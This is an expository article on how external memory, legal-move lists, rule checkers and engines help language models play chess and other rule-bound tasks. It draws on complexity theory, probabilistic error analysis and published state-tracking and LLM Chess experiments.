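# External memory, rule checkers and engines for language models on rule-bound tasks

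## What a model needs to know before it can make a legal move

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and generates text in reply. Developers now use these models for tasks with fixed rules and many steps, such as playing chess, solving a disc puzzle, steering a character through a video game or changing a large codebase. The model rarely works alone. Other software may record past moves, list the legal moves, reject illegal ones or pass the decision to a specialised program. With these aids, a system can finish a task that the model would fail on its own. How much of the success is due to the model depends on which of its shortcomings the aids compensated for.

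The software around the model is usually called a harness, or scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, stores information, runs tools and carries out the model's actions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build such systems, that the harness is an essential part of a practical agent, because a model alone lacks the structure that determines which information it receives and which actions it can take.

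### One call at a time

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. When the user answers, the harness sends everything again, including earlier tool calls, with the new message at the end.

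A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so everything it needs must be sent again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, which means developers send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI's conversation objects last across sessions. Developers then don't have to resend the conversation, but storing it doesn't change how the model remembers. OpenAI's servers feed the earlier turns back to the model, and the company bills them as input again each time.

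A model's context is the text and images it receives for one response. Anything the harness leaves out of the context is lost to the model, including the model's own earlier reasoning. If the model works out on move ten that an option is no longer available, it has to work this out again on move eleven unless the harness returns the earlier reasoning or the conclusion appears in the visible text. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to send back every item of a response.

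A model can also lose facts partway through a task. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text one call can involve. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit a detail that had been in the context for hours. The history may also not be genuine, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no separate record to compare them with.

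A chess harness follows the same pattern. It sends the model a description of the game, reads a move from the reply, plays it on a board kept in program memory, gets the opponent's move and builds the next prompt. The designer can let the transcript grow, or discard it each turn and send only a description of the current board. That description is shorter and easier to read than the transcript, but it can omit information the rules depend on.

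### Four deficits

The state of a game or procedure is everything about the present situation needed to determine which actions the rules permit and what follows from each. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. For example, a player whose king has already moved may not castle, even if the king has returned to its original square. In castling, the king moves two squares toward a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed.

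Suppose a model castles after its king has moved and returned to its starting square. If the prompt contained only a diagram of the pieces, the cause was missing state, meaning that the rules depend on a fact absent from the context, and even a grandmaster would have had to guess. If the prompt contained every move of the game, the model failed to account for the king's earlier moves. This is a derivation failure, an error in working out a fact that the context determines. Or the model may have tracked the king correctly but lacked the rule. A model can also castle legally and allow checkmate, in which case it had all the information it needed but chose a bad move.

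The cause of an illegal move can't be identified from the move alone, so finding it takes an experiment. If adding a missing fact about the position to the prompt removes the error, the model lacked that fact. If the prompt already listed every move and stating the current position removes the error, the model had failed to work out the position from the moves. Asking the model about the rule directly tests whether it knows the rule. The cause matters because each aid helps with only some of these problems.

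| Aid | What it can repair | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Move history | Missing state | Working out the current position from the moves |
| Memory flag (a small stored value, such as whether the king has moved) | One missing fact, already worked out | Every fact that nobody thought to store |
| List of legal moves | Missing state, derivation failure and ignorance of the rules, as far as they affect legality | Choosing from the list |
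| Rule checker (a program that accepts or rejects a proposed move) | Nothing directly; it stops illegal moves of any origin | Finding a legal move, then a good one |
| Engine (a program that chooses or evaluates moves) | Bad choices | Very little, if the engine picks the move |

Zhou and colleagues borrow the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's idea that an external aid often changes the task rather than improving the abilities of the person who uses it. A shopping list, for example, replaces recalling with recognising, without improving anyone's memory. Similarly, a list of legal moves changes a model's task from producing a legal move to picking one from the list. A perfect legality score with such a list doesn't show whether the model knows how a knight moves.

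The aids also need the game state. A rule checker that receives only the arrangement of the pieces is no better able than the model to judge whether castling is legal, because it does not know whether the king or rook has already moved. Some part of the system has to record such moves as they happen, and it matters a good deal whether that part is a chess program, which updates its records mechanically, or the model's own notes, which can be wrong.

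### Identical boards with different legal moves

Besides castling, several other rules in the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2023) depend on earlier moves, including en passant. A pawn normally advances one square but may advance two on its first move. If a two-square advance puts it directly beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move.

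The positions of the pieces on a chessboard don't always determine which moves are legal. Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row, and they write a pawn move as the square where the pawn lands. In a game that begins 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5, White's pawn stands on e5 and Black's has just jumped from d7 to d5, next to it. White may now play 3.exd6, taking the black pawn en passant. A game that begins 1.e3 d6 2.e4 d5 3.e5 a6 reaches the same position of the pieces, again with White to move. But here the black pawn reached d5 in two single steps, and Black has moved a different pawn since, so the capture on d6 is illegal.

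Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which records a chess position as one line of text with six fields, distinguishes them. The first field is `rnbqkbnr/1pp1pppp/p7/3pP3/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR` in both games.

| FEN field | What it records | After 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 | After 1.e3 d6 2.e4 d5 3.e5 a6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | Contents of each row from the eighth to the first; capitals for White, small letters for Black, digits for runs of empty squares | as above | as above |
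| Side to move | w or b | w | w |
| Castling rights | K and Q for White's king side and queen side, k and q for Black's | KQkq | KQkq |
| En passant square | The square that a pawn has just jumped over, or a dash | d6 | - |
| Halfmove clock | Single moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move | 0 | 0 |
| Move number | Rises by one after each Black move | 3 | 4 |

The records therefore end in `w KQkq d6 0 3` and `w KQkq - 0 4`. The move numbers also differ, but they don't affect which moves are legal. White's legal moves differ only because the first record has d6 where the second has a dash.

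The castling field does the same job over a longer stretch of moves. Suppose that after 1.e4 e5 the players continue 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8. The board is now the same as it was after 1.e4 e5, with the same player to move. Neither side can castle yet in either game, because bishops and knights still stand between the kings and rooks. But if both games continue with Nf3 Nc6, Bc4 Bc5, White may castle on the next move only in the game where the kings never moved. The FEN after 3...Ke8 already has a dash in the castling field instead of KQkq, and its clock is at 4. A model prompted with only a drawing of the board at that point would be unable to tell, three moves later, whether White may castle.

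The castling and en passant fields are memory flags in the sense of the table above. Each summarises part of the game's history in a few characters, and if a program updates them after every move, the model does not have to reconstruct that history itself. Four of FEN's six fields (castling rights, the en passant square and the two counters) summarise something about earlier moves, though FEN records no other history. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, therefore slightly overstates the limitation when it says that FEN "conveys no history".

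The main alternative to FEN is Portable Game Notation (PGN), which records the whole game as a list of moves. A PGN record from the normal starting position contains all the state, including who has castled, which pawn just advanced two squares, and how often a position has occurred. But as Song and colleagues note, getting a mid-game position from the list requires replaying the moves, which creates a risk of derivation failure. FEN removes most of that derivation but omits some of the state. Researchers have run chess experiments that supply these facts separately and together.

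A model can have a complete FEN record and still misjudge the position. Song and colleagues gave six models positions without pawns, then rotated the boards, which leaves the positions' value unchanged. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, misjudged the unrotated positions by the value of about 3.6 pawns on average and the rotated ones by more than 25. The study measured evaluation, not legality, but the rotated records were just as complete, so missing information cannot explain the larger errors.

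### Repetition, which FEN leaves out

Under FIDE's rules, a player may claim a draw when the same position has appeared at least three times with the same player to move. At the fifth appearance, the game ends in a draw without a claim. Repetition affects what follows from a move, though not how the pieces move, so the game state must include a record of it.

A FEN record doesn't include how many times a position has occurred, which determines whether a player may claim a draw by threefold repetition. For example, in one game both players bring out a knight and return it, twice (1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8 3.Nf3 Nf6 4.Ng1 Ng8). In another, each player brings out both knights and then returns them (1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 Nc6 3.Nb1 Nb8 4.Ng1 Ng8). Both games end with the same FEN record, `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 8 5`. White may claim a draw in the first game, where the starting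 position has occurred three times, but not in the second, where it has occurred only twice. A model, rule checker or chess engine that works from the FEN record alone cannot determine whether White may claim a draw.

The harness therefore has to supply either the history or a count of repetitions. The history only needs to go back to the last pawn move or capture, and the halfmove clock shows how far back that is. No earlier position can recur, because pawns never move backward and captured pieces never return.

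A harness that checks for repetition by comparing the text of FEN records can miss repeated positions. FIDE counts two positions as the same only if both the pieces and the possible moves are the same. FEN, as software commonly writes it, records an en passant square after every two-square pawn advance, even when no enemy pawn is in place to capture. After 1.e4 e5, the en passant field is e6. If both sides then move a knight out and back, the field is a dash, although the position is the same under the Laws.

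FIDE's Laws of Chess address the same problem for human players by requiring each player in a standard tournament game to write down both sides' moves as the game goes on. The players must check any repetition claim themselves, under the arbiter's supervision, and may not use any other notes or advice. A harness that shows a model the moves so far gives it roughly the same record a tournament player has. Providing a list of legal moves goes well beyond that, and using an engine would get a human player disqualified.

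### Small error rates over many moves

Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If each move is legal with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then n moves in a row are all legal with probability pⁿ. An ordinary game has about 40 moves per player. If a model plays a legal move 99% of the time, the probability that all 40 of its moves are legal is 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, so it makes at least one illegal move in about a third of such games. At 99.9%, the probability that all 40 are legal rises to 0.96.

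Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and a model at 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point allows a task ten times as long, but it would be hard to see on a test of single moves.

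A model's chance of finishing a game depends heavily on what happens after an illegal move. Under FIDE rules, the arbiter restores the position after a player's first completed illegal move and gives the opponent two extra minutes; a second one normally loses the game. The 99% model would then get through its 40 moves with probability 0.94. Many harnesses instead let the model try again several times on every move. If attempts are independent, the chance that r of them all fail is (1 − p)ʳ, which shrinks quickly as r grows.

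| Chance that one attempt is legal | 40 moves, one attempt each | Up to two attempts | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.99996 |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.99996 | 0.99999996 |

A legal-move rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it counts first attempts or final ones. A model whose attempts are legal 90% of the time, with three attempts per move, finishes as many games as a model at 99.9% with one. The number of completed games therefore doesn't show that the first model errs a hundred times as often.

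These gains depend on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. The simplest reason is that whatever caused the first error is still present on the retry. If the prompt doesn't show that the king has moved, for example, the model still lacks that information when it tries again. Suppose that half of a model's 1% of illegal moves come from positions in which it will fail however often it tries. The chance of completing 40 moves then levels off at about 0.82, and thirty attempts per move are hardly better than three. If all of its errors come from such positions, retries don't help and the chance stays at 0.67. Voting among several answers, a method used in a million-move solution of the Tower of Hanoi, is also less effective when the answers share a mistake.

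Past errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The context contained all the information needed, so any mistake was a derivation failure. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

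The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased.

A harness that leaves rejected moves in the context may run into this effect, although the experiment measured later steps of a sum, not second attempts at the same step. A rejection could also help, since a message that the king has already moved could make the second attempt much better than the first. Sinha and colleagues found that models which write out their reasoning before answering were not thrown off by earlier mistakes. One such model, OpenAI's GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn in 2025. Earlier mistakes are therefore less of a concern with newer models, but better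 reasoning does not supply a fact that is missing from the prompt.

Clearing the context before each step would hide old errors from the model, but *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles in which the prompt already contains the solution strategy, found that running every step in complete isolation makes local errors irreversible. A chess harness, for example, might ask the model to write out the new position after each move and pass only that text to the next call. If the model leaves out a knight, the knight is gone for the rest of the game, because later calls have nothing to check the position against. A harness that keeps the board in its own chess program avoids this, because each prompt starts from the true position whatever the model wrote before.

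## How well models track state from the context alone

A model that has only a list of moves, and no outside program to keep the board, must work out the position itself. Researchers call this state tracking. The list determines the position, so any mistake is a derivation failure. There appears to be a limit on how much of this work a model can do in a single step, according to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. But that limit explains few of the errors researchers have measured.

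### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the network passes the whole context through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in the context at once, using what the layer below computed for the other tokens. A longer game gives each layer more to process, but the number of layers is fixed, so the network takes the same number of consecutive steps to produce a token after ten moves as after ten thousand.

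Theorists analyse this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn several bits into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. The argument about transformers compares two classes of problems:

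- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Their gates may take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, if the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

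Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can count inputs as a threshold gate does. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC0 circuits can reproduce a single pass through a transformer. Their proof assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If a problem lies outside TC0, no such transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length.

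### Rearranging five objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. The task is to say where each cup ends up after n instructions. Following the instructions in order takes n steps. A circuit can work faster by merging each adjacent pair of instructions into a single rearrangement, all at the same time, then doing the same to the resulting list. Each round halves the list, so a thousand instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, which puts the problem in NC1.

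For fewer than five cups, a constant number of rounds is enough. Two cups have changed places if the number of swaps is odd, and threshold gates can count the swaps in constant depth. Three or four cups need a few more stages of counting, but the number of stages still doesn't depend on n. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five cups, and a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s gives a reason to doubt that one exists. It shows that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, meaning that any problem in NC1 can be turned into a list of five-cup rearrangements of manageable length. A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore give a constant-depth method for everything in NC1.

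Barrington's construction uses rearrangements of cups to compute logic. One list of instructions performs a rearrangement *a* if a statement x is true and otherwise leaves the cups where they are. A second list does the same with a rearrangement *b* and a statement y. The construction runs the list for *a*, the list for *b*, the list for *a* in reverse and then the list for *b* in reverse. If x is false, the steps for *a* do nothing, so *b* and its reversal cancel out. Likewise, if y is false, *a* and its reversal cancel out. The cups can end up in a new order only if both statements are true.

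For example, let *a* send the cup in position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let *b* send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. If x and y are both true, the four lists together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. Like *a* and *b*, this is a single cycle through all five positions, so it can stand for "x and y" in the next layer of logic. One extra rearrangement at the end of a list turns "x" into "not x", and any circuit can be built from "and" and "not". Each layer makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂(n) gives a list of about n²ᶜ instructions, a fixed power of n. With three or four cups the method fails, because after a few layers every cup always stays in place.

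If TC0 and NC1 differ, the five-cup problem lies outside TC0. No transformer with a fixed number of layers could then solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

### Written steps and bounded games

A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for each token, with everything it has written so far in its context. If it writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, each pass has to apply only one instruction to the latest order, however long the list is. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that transformers can solve problems of this kind if they can write enough intermediate text. The amount of text has to grow with the list, because a fixed number of extra passes still amounts to a constant-depth circuit.

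Written reasoning has much the same effect as a harness that shows the current board on every turn, because both replace one long derivation with many short ones. But the model can make mistakes in its own record, and later steps build on them, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

The limit also applies only to lists of unlimited length. For any maximum length, a constant-depth circuit exists, if only as an enormous table with an entry for every possible input. Chess games under FIDE's rules have a maximum length, because the number of positions is finite and the repetition rule limits how often each can occur. The table for chess would be far too large to build, but merging in pairs needs a much smaller circuit. An ordinary 40-move game has 80 single moves, and merging 80 cup rearrangements takes only seven rounds. Even the small transformer GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers.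 The theorem therefore does not rule out a model following a game of normal length in one pass. Only experiments can show whether training produces a network that does so.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation of TC0 and NC1 as widely believed but unproven, and its own hardness result assumes it. Compositions like the one with five cups are among the problems that might demonstrate the separation. A proof would have to show that some problem in NC1 needs more gates than any fixed power of n in any constant-depth threshold circuit. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026), researchers had no such bound for any explicit problem and lacked strong bounds even for circuits of depth three.

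Whether TC0 and NC1 are different appears to be still an open question in early December 2026, although AI systems have settled many open problems since the summer. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs that OpenAI released in October, contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has a title about separating TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked the proof as the field's most important result of the year so far, but wrote that it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

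Most experts believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but their belief is weaker evidence than it used to be. The theorist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that 2 was the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's AI has now proved that the exponent is 9/4. Experts also disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Aaronson feels that a proof is not far off, while Fortnow wrote a week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that there are no good approaches and that a proof is unlikely within Fortnow's lifetime. Such a proof would not by itself settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

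If the two classes turned out to be equal, the theoretical limit would disappear, but existing models would make the same mistakes as before.

### Accuracy over ten updates

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measures those mistakes with three simple tasks. Each gives a starting situation, then up to ten updates, then a question about the result.

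- In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and pairs of them swap places. The question is whether one person is now to the left or right of another.
- In HandSwap, one of three people holds an apple, one a banana and one nothing, and pairs of them swap what they hold. The question is what a given person holds at the end.
- In Lights, five switches control the lights in three rooms. The question is whether a given light is on after a series of presses.

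In one HandSwap example, A starts with the apple, B with the banana and C with nothing. C swaps with B, then A with C, then C with A. C ends up with the banana. The prompt contains everything needed to find the answer, so a wrong answer cannot be due to missing information.

The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included a solved example, and in half of the runs the researchers also told the model to write out its reasoning (chain of thought). They ran 50 episodes per experiment and asked about the state after each number of updates from zero to ten. For comparison, they scored a "stateless" program that ignores every update and answers from the starting state.

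| HandSwap: correct answers after | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
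| Stateless program | 100% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 34% |

All the models in the table answered perfectly when there were no swaps, so they understood the question. After five swaps, GPT-3.5 did no better than the program that ignored the swaps. Written reasoning helped Llama 3 70B a lot in HandSwap, and after ten updates it also raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 84% in LinearWorld and from 68% to 98% in Lights.

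The limit on fixed-depth circuits cannot explain these failures. LinearWorld and HandSwap involve only three people, and a constant number of counting stages is enough to track any number of swaps among three objects. Lights is easier because each switch sets a light on or off, so the model only needs to find the last press that affects a room. That may be why Mixtral with reasoning scored 78% after ten presses in Lights but only 38% after ten swaps in HandSwap, although guessing also succeeds more often with two options than with three. The models could in principle have answered all three tasks in one pass, but their training hadn't taught them a reliable way to do it.

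GPT-4o's results also don't show that it could track state without writing out the steps, because it probably wrote them out even when it wasn't told to reason. Without that instruction, its answers still got longer as the number of updates increased, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.91 when the researchers asked for reasoning. For Llama 3 70B, the same instruction raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.79.

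For GPT-3.5, reasoning helped after one swap and hardly at all after two. Written steps are only useful if each is correct, and the weaker models often failed to update the situation coherently after a swap. They did better in a variant of LinearWorld in which people moved a given number of units to the left or right. There the models could add up each person's moves separately, in any order. This doesn't work for swaps, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left everyone.

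Some correct answers required no tracking. When Rezaee and colleagues put five people in the line instead of three, accuracy didn't fall, even though there were many more possible arrangements. With more people, a random question is more likely to be about two people whose order never changed, so the starting arrangement gives the right answer. Models were less accurate on questions restricted to pairs whose order had changed, and the gap was largest for models that did well with few updates and badly with many.

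The perfect scores are also imprecise, because a model with a true error rate of about 6% could still answer all 50 questions correctly. If a model is 94% reliable over ten swaps and its mistakes are independent, it would get through a hundred swaps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. GPT-5's long run in the running-total experiment shows that newer models can go much further when they write out their reasoning, but a sum is the easier kind of task, in which the order of the updates doesn't affect the result.

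### Chess from the move list

In an earlier paper, *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested state tracking in chess. They trained a small network with the 12-layer GPT-2 architecture from scratch on move lists from up to 200,000 games, without showing it a board or the rules. Each move was written as its starting and ending squares, such as f1b5 for a bishop moving from f1 to b5.

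The researchers tested the network by giving it the first 51 to 100 moves of a game outside its training data and the starting square of the next move. They checked whether the ending square it rated most likely was legal. They did this for 1,000 positions and sorted the errors by cause.

| Training games | Legal answers | Piece can't move that way | Another piece in the way | King left in check |
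|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the network almost stopped moving pieces in ways they cannot move, such as sending a bishop along a row. The other two errors, which involve blocked paths and kings in check, declined more slowly. Avoiding them requires working out the positions of several pieces from the move list and combining them. The network located individual pieces well. A version trained with occasional piece-type labels could name a square holding a movable piece of a given type at least 99.6% of the time.

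The labels also helped the network learn from less data. With 15,000 training games, they raised the share of legal answers from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test games had no labels. With 200,000 games, the labels made little difference.

The network's answers were legal 97.7% of the time when the researchers asked about the piece the player actually moved, but only 91.9% of the time when they asked about a randomly chosen piece that could legally move. Part of the difference comes from kings, whose moves more often leave them in check. Kings made up 33% of the random choices but only about 13% of the real ones. The network may also have learned what players usually do in a situation, rather than a general way to test whether a path is clear. A legal-move rate from ordinary play can therefore overstate how well a model tracks the board. At 97.7% per move, a player would complete 40 moves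 without an illegal one only about 39% of the time.

Toshniwal and colleagues then restricted the network's attention to the 50 most recent tokens, or 25 single moves. With 50,000 training games, the share of legal answers fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. Except for castling and en passant, a player can tell how the pieces can move from the current board alone. This network received only the moves, and a rook that last moved forty moves ago does not appear in the last 25. A harness that cuts off the start of a long move list creates the same problem unless it supplies the current position.

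## Chess: supplying the board, the legal moves and the past moves

A chess harness can store the board and show the model the current position on every turn, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a long list of moves. It can also list the legal moves or the moves played so far. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's post on the chess site Lichess, argues that language models play badly mostly because people prompt them badly. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, measured how much such aids matter by switching individual aids on and off while models played a very weak opponent.

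### Three tools and a random opponent

LLM Chess starts a new conversation for every move. The first message tells the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces and offers it three tools. One returns a drawing of the board in chess symbols, one returns a list of the legal moves, and one makes a move. The message doesn't include the board or the list, so the model has to call the first two tools to see them, but it can move without calling either. The conversation ends once the model makes a legal move, and the next one includes no past moves or earlier reasoning.

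The model has ten exchanges to produce a move, and three attempts at each exchange to give a valid reply. Maxim Saplin, who started the project in 2024, describes a stricter version in which the model loses the game on its third mistake anywhere in the conversation. A mistake can be an illegal move or a reply that the harness can't read. After an illegal move, the harness sends back the rejected move and the position in FEN, but not the reason the move was illegal.

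The opponent plays random legal moves. A game is a draw if it reaches 100 moves by each side. The score is the average result as a percentage, with a win counted as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

A competent player should easily beat an opponent that moves at random. In Saplin's trials, the chess engine Stockfish won every game against it, in 32 moves on average. When two random players met, White won only 10.5% of the games, so a model that picked blindly from the list of legal moves would score about 50%. Many models did no better. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, drew 90% of its games and scored about 48%. Saplin wondered early on whether supplying the list reduces chess to picking an item from it, and that is a fair description of how models scoring near 50% played.

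### Ten settings, thirty games each

Kolasani and colleagues varied the aids they gave two models, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini. Both models write out reasoning before they answer, and both ran at their low effort setting. Each score in the table comes from 30 games.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: three tools, board drawn in chess symbols | 61.7 | 73.3 |
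| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always in the prompt, only the move tool left | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn in letters (ASCII) | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as FEN, no legal-move tool | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Past moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Past moves added, only the move tool left | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Default, but the model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

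Luck can affect a score over thirty games a lot, and how much depends on the number of draws. If the average score m is above one half, the variance of a single game ranges from (1 − m)(m − ½), if the model never loses, to m(1 − m), if it never draws. Dividing the variance by 30 and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is between 3.9 and 8.9 points for Grok's default score.

The next table applies this to the differences between settings. It gives two 95% margins for each difference, the first assuming as many draws as the scores allow and the second assuming none. Some differences are 0.1 off the result of subtracting the rounded scores.

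| Change | Grok 3 Mini | Margin | o4-mini | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves always in the prompt | +6.7 | 11 to 24 | +20.0 | 11 to 18 |
| Only the move tool left | +10.0 | 12 to 24 | +23.3 | 10 to 17 |
| FEN instead of the drawing | +1.7 | 11 to 24 | +21.7 | 10 to 18 |
| Legal-move tool removed (compared with FEN) | −26.7 | 11 to 24 | −8.3 | 10 to 14 |
| Past moves added | +13.3 | 12 to 23 | +3.3 | 13 to 22 |

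Four differences exceed even the wider margin: Grok's fall without the legal-move tool, and o4-mini's three gains from a fuller prompt or a FEN board. The three gains are all measured against the same 30 default games, so bad luck in those games could have inflated them all. This is unlikely, because o4-mini scored only 70.9% over a larger sample of 74 default games.

Grok's gain from past moves exceeds the narrower margin but not the wider one. In ten comparisons, at least one difference would exceed a 95% margin by chance roughly 40% of the time. Playing White instead of Black also raised Grok's score by 16.7 points, more than any aid added to the default set-up did.

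### Help for models that were not breaking the rules

In the larger default samples, the two models lost points mostly through draws, and neither lost a game through illegal moves or unreadable replies. The percentages work out to 10 wins, 41 draws and one loss for Grok, and 32 wins, 41 draws and one loss for o4-mini, with both losses by checkmate. Most of the draws came at the 100-move limit, which ended 63.5% of Grok's games and 28.4% of o4-mini's. Stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, ended another 13.5% of Grok's games and 17.6% of o4-mini's.

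With the legal moves always in view, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. The gain came from winning more of the games in which it was already ahead, not from avoiding forfeits. The list gave o4-mini no new information, because it could already request the legal moves at any time.

Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the right tools. For example, the design allows a model to request the list of legal moves and pick one without ever looking at the board. The move would be legal, but the model would be guessing at its effect because the position wouldn't be in its context. A harness can prevent this by putting the position in the prompt.

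### What a list of legal moves gives away

A list of legal moves also gives information that a drawing of the board doesn't show. In the earlier pair of games with identical boards, only one list contains the en passant capture, written e5d6. Castling appears as a two-square king move (e8g8 or e8c8 for Black), which the chess program leaves out if the king has moved before. A model that picks from the list can therefore stay within the rules without knowing about castling rights.

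The list of legal moves still gives less information than the castling flags in a FEN record. It includes only moves that are legal now. While a bishop stands between the king and the rook, castling is not on the list whether or not the player still has the right to it, so the list doesn't show whether moving the king would forfeit that right. It also covers only the model's own moves, so it doesn't show whether the opponent can castle.

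With a FEN board, o4-mini scored 95.0%, up from 73.3% in the default setting. The castling and en passant flags in FEN are probably not the reason. The model could already check whether those moves were legal, because it had the legal-move tool in both settings. An ASCII board, which shows the pieces as letters and has no flags, raised the score to 88.3%. That is more than two thirds of the gain, and the remaining 6.7 points are within the sampling error. Nearly all the default games that o4-mini failed to win were draws, which a castling flag would seldom have turned into wins.

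Perhaps o4-mini reads letters better than chess symbols. FEN's halfmove clock could also indicate to a model that it is making no progress. Running the same games with the castling and en passant fields blanked out would separate these explanations. Grok's score with FEN was within two points of the default, so there is no gain to explain.

### Taking the list away

When Kolasani and colleagues removed the legal-move tool, they also replaced the drawing of the board with FEN, because the models would otherwise have had no way to know the castling and en passant rights. The fair comparison is therefore with the FEN row. The paper's main text instead uses the default row, which makes o4-mini appear to do better without the list of legal moves, but that comparison combines the effects of removing the tool and changing the board format.

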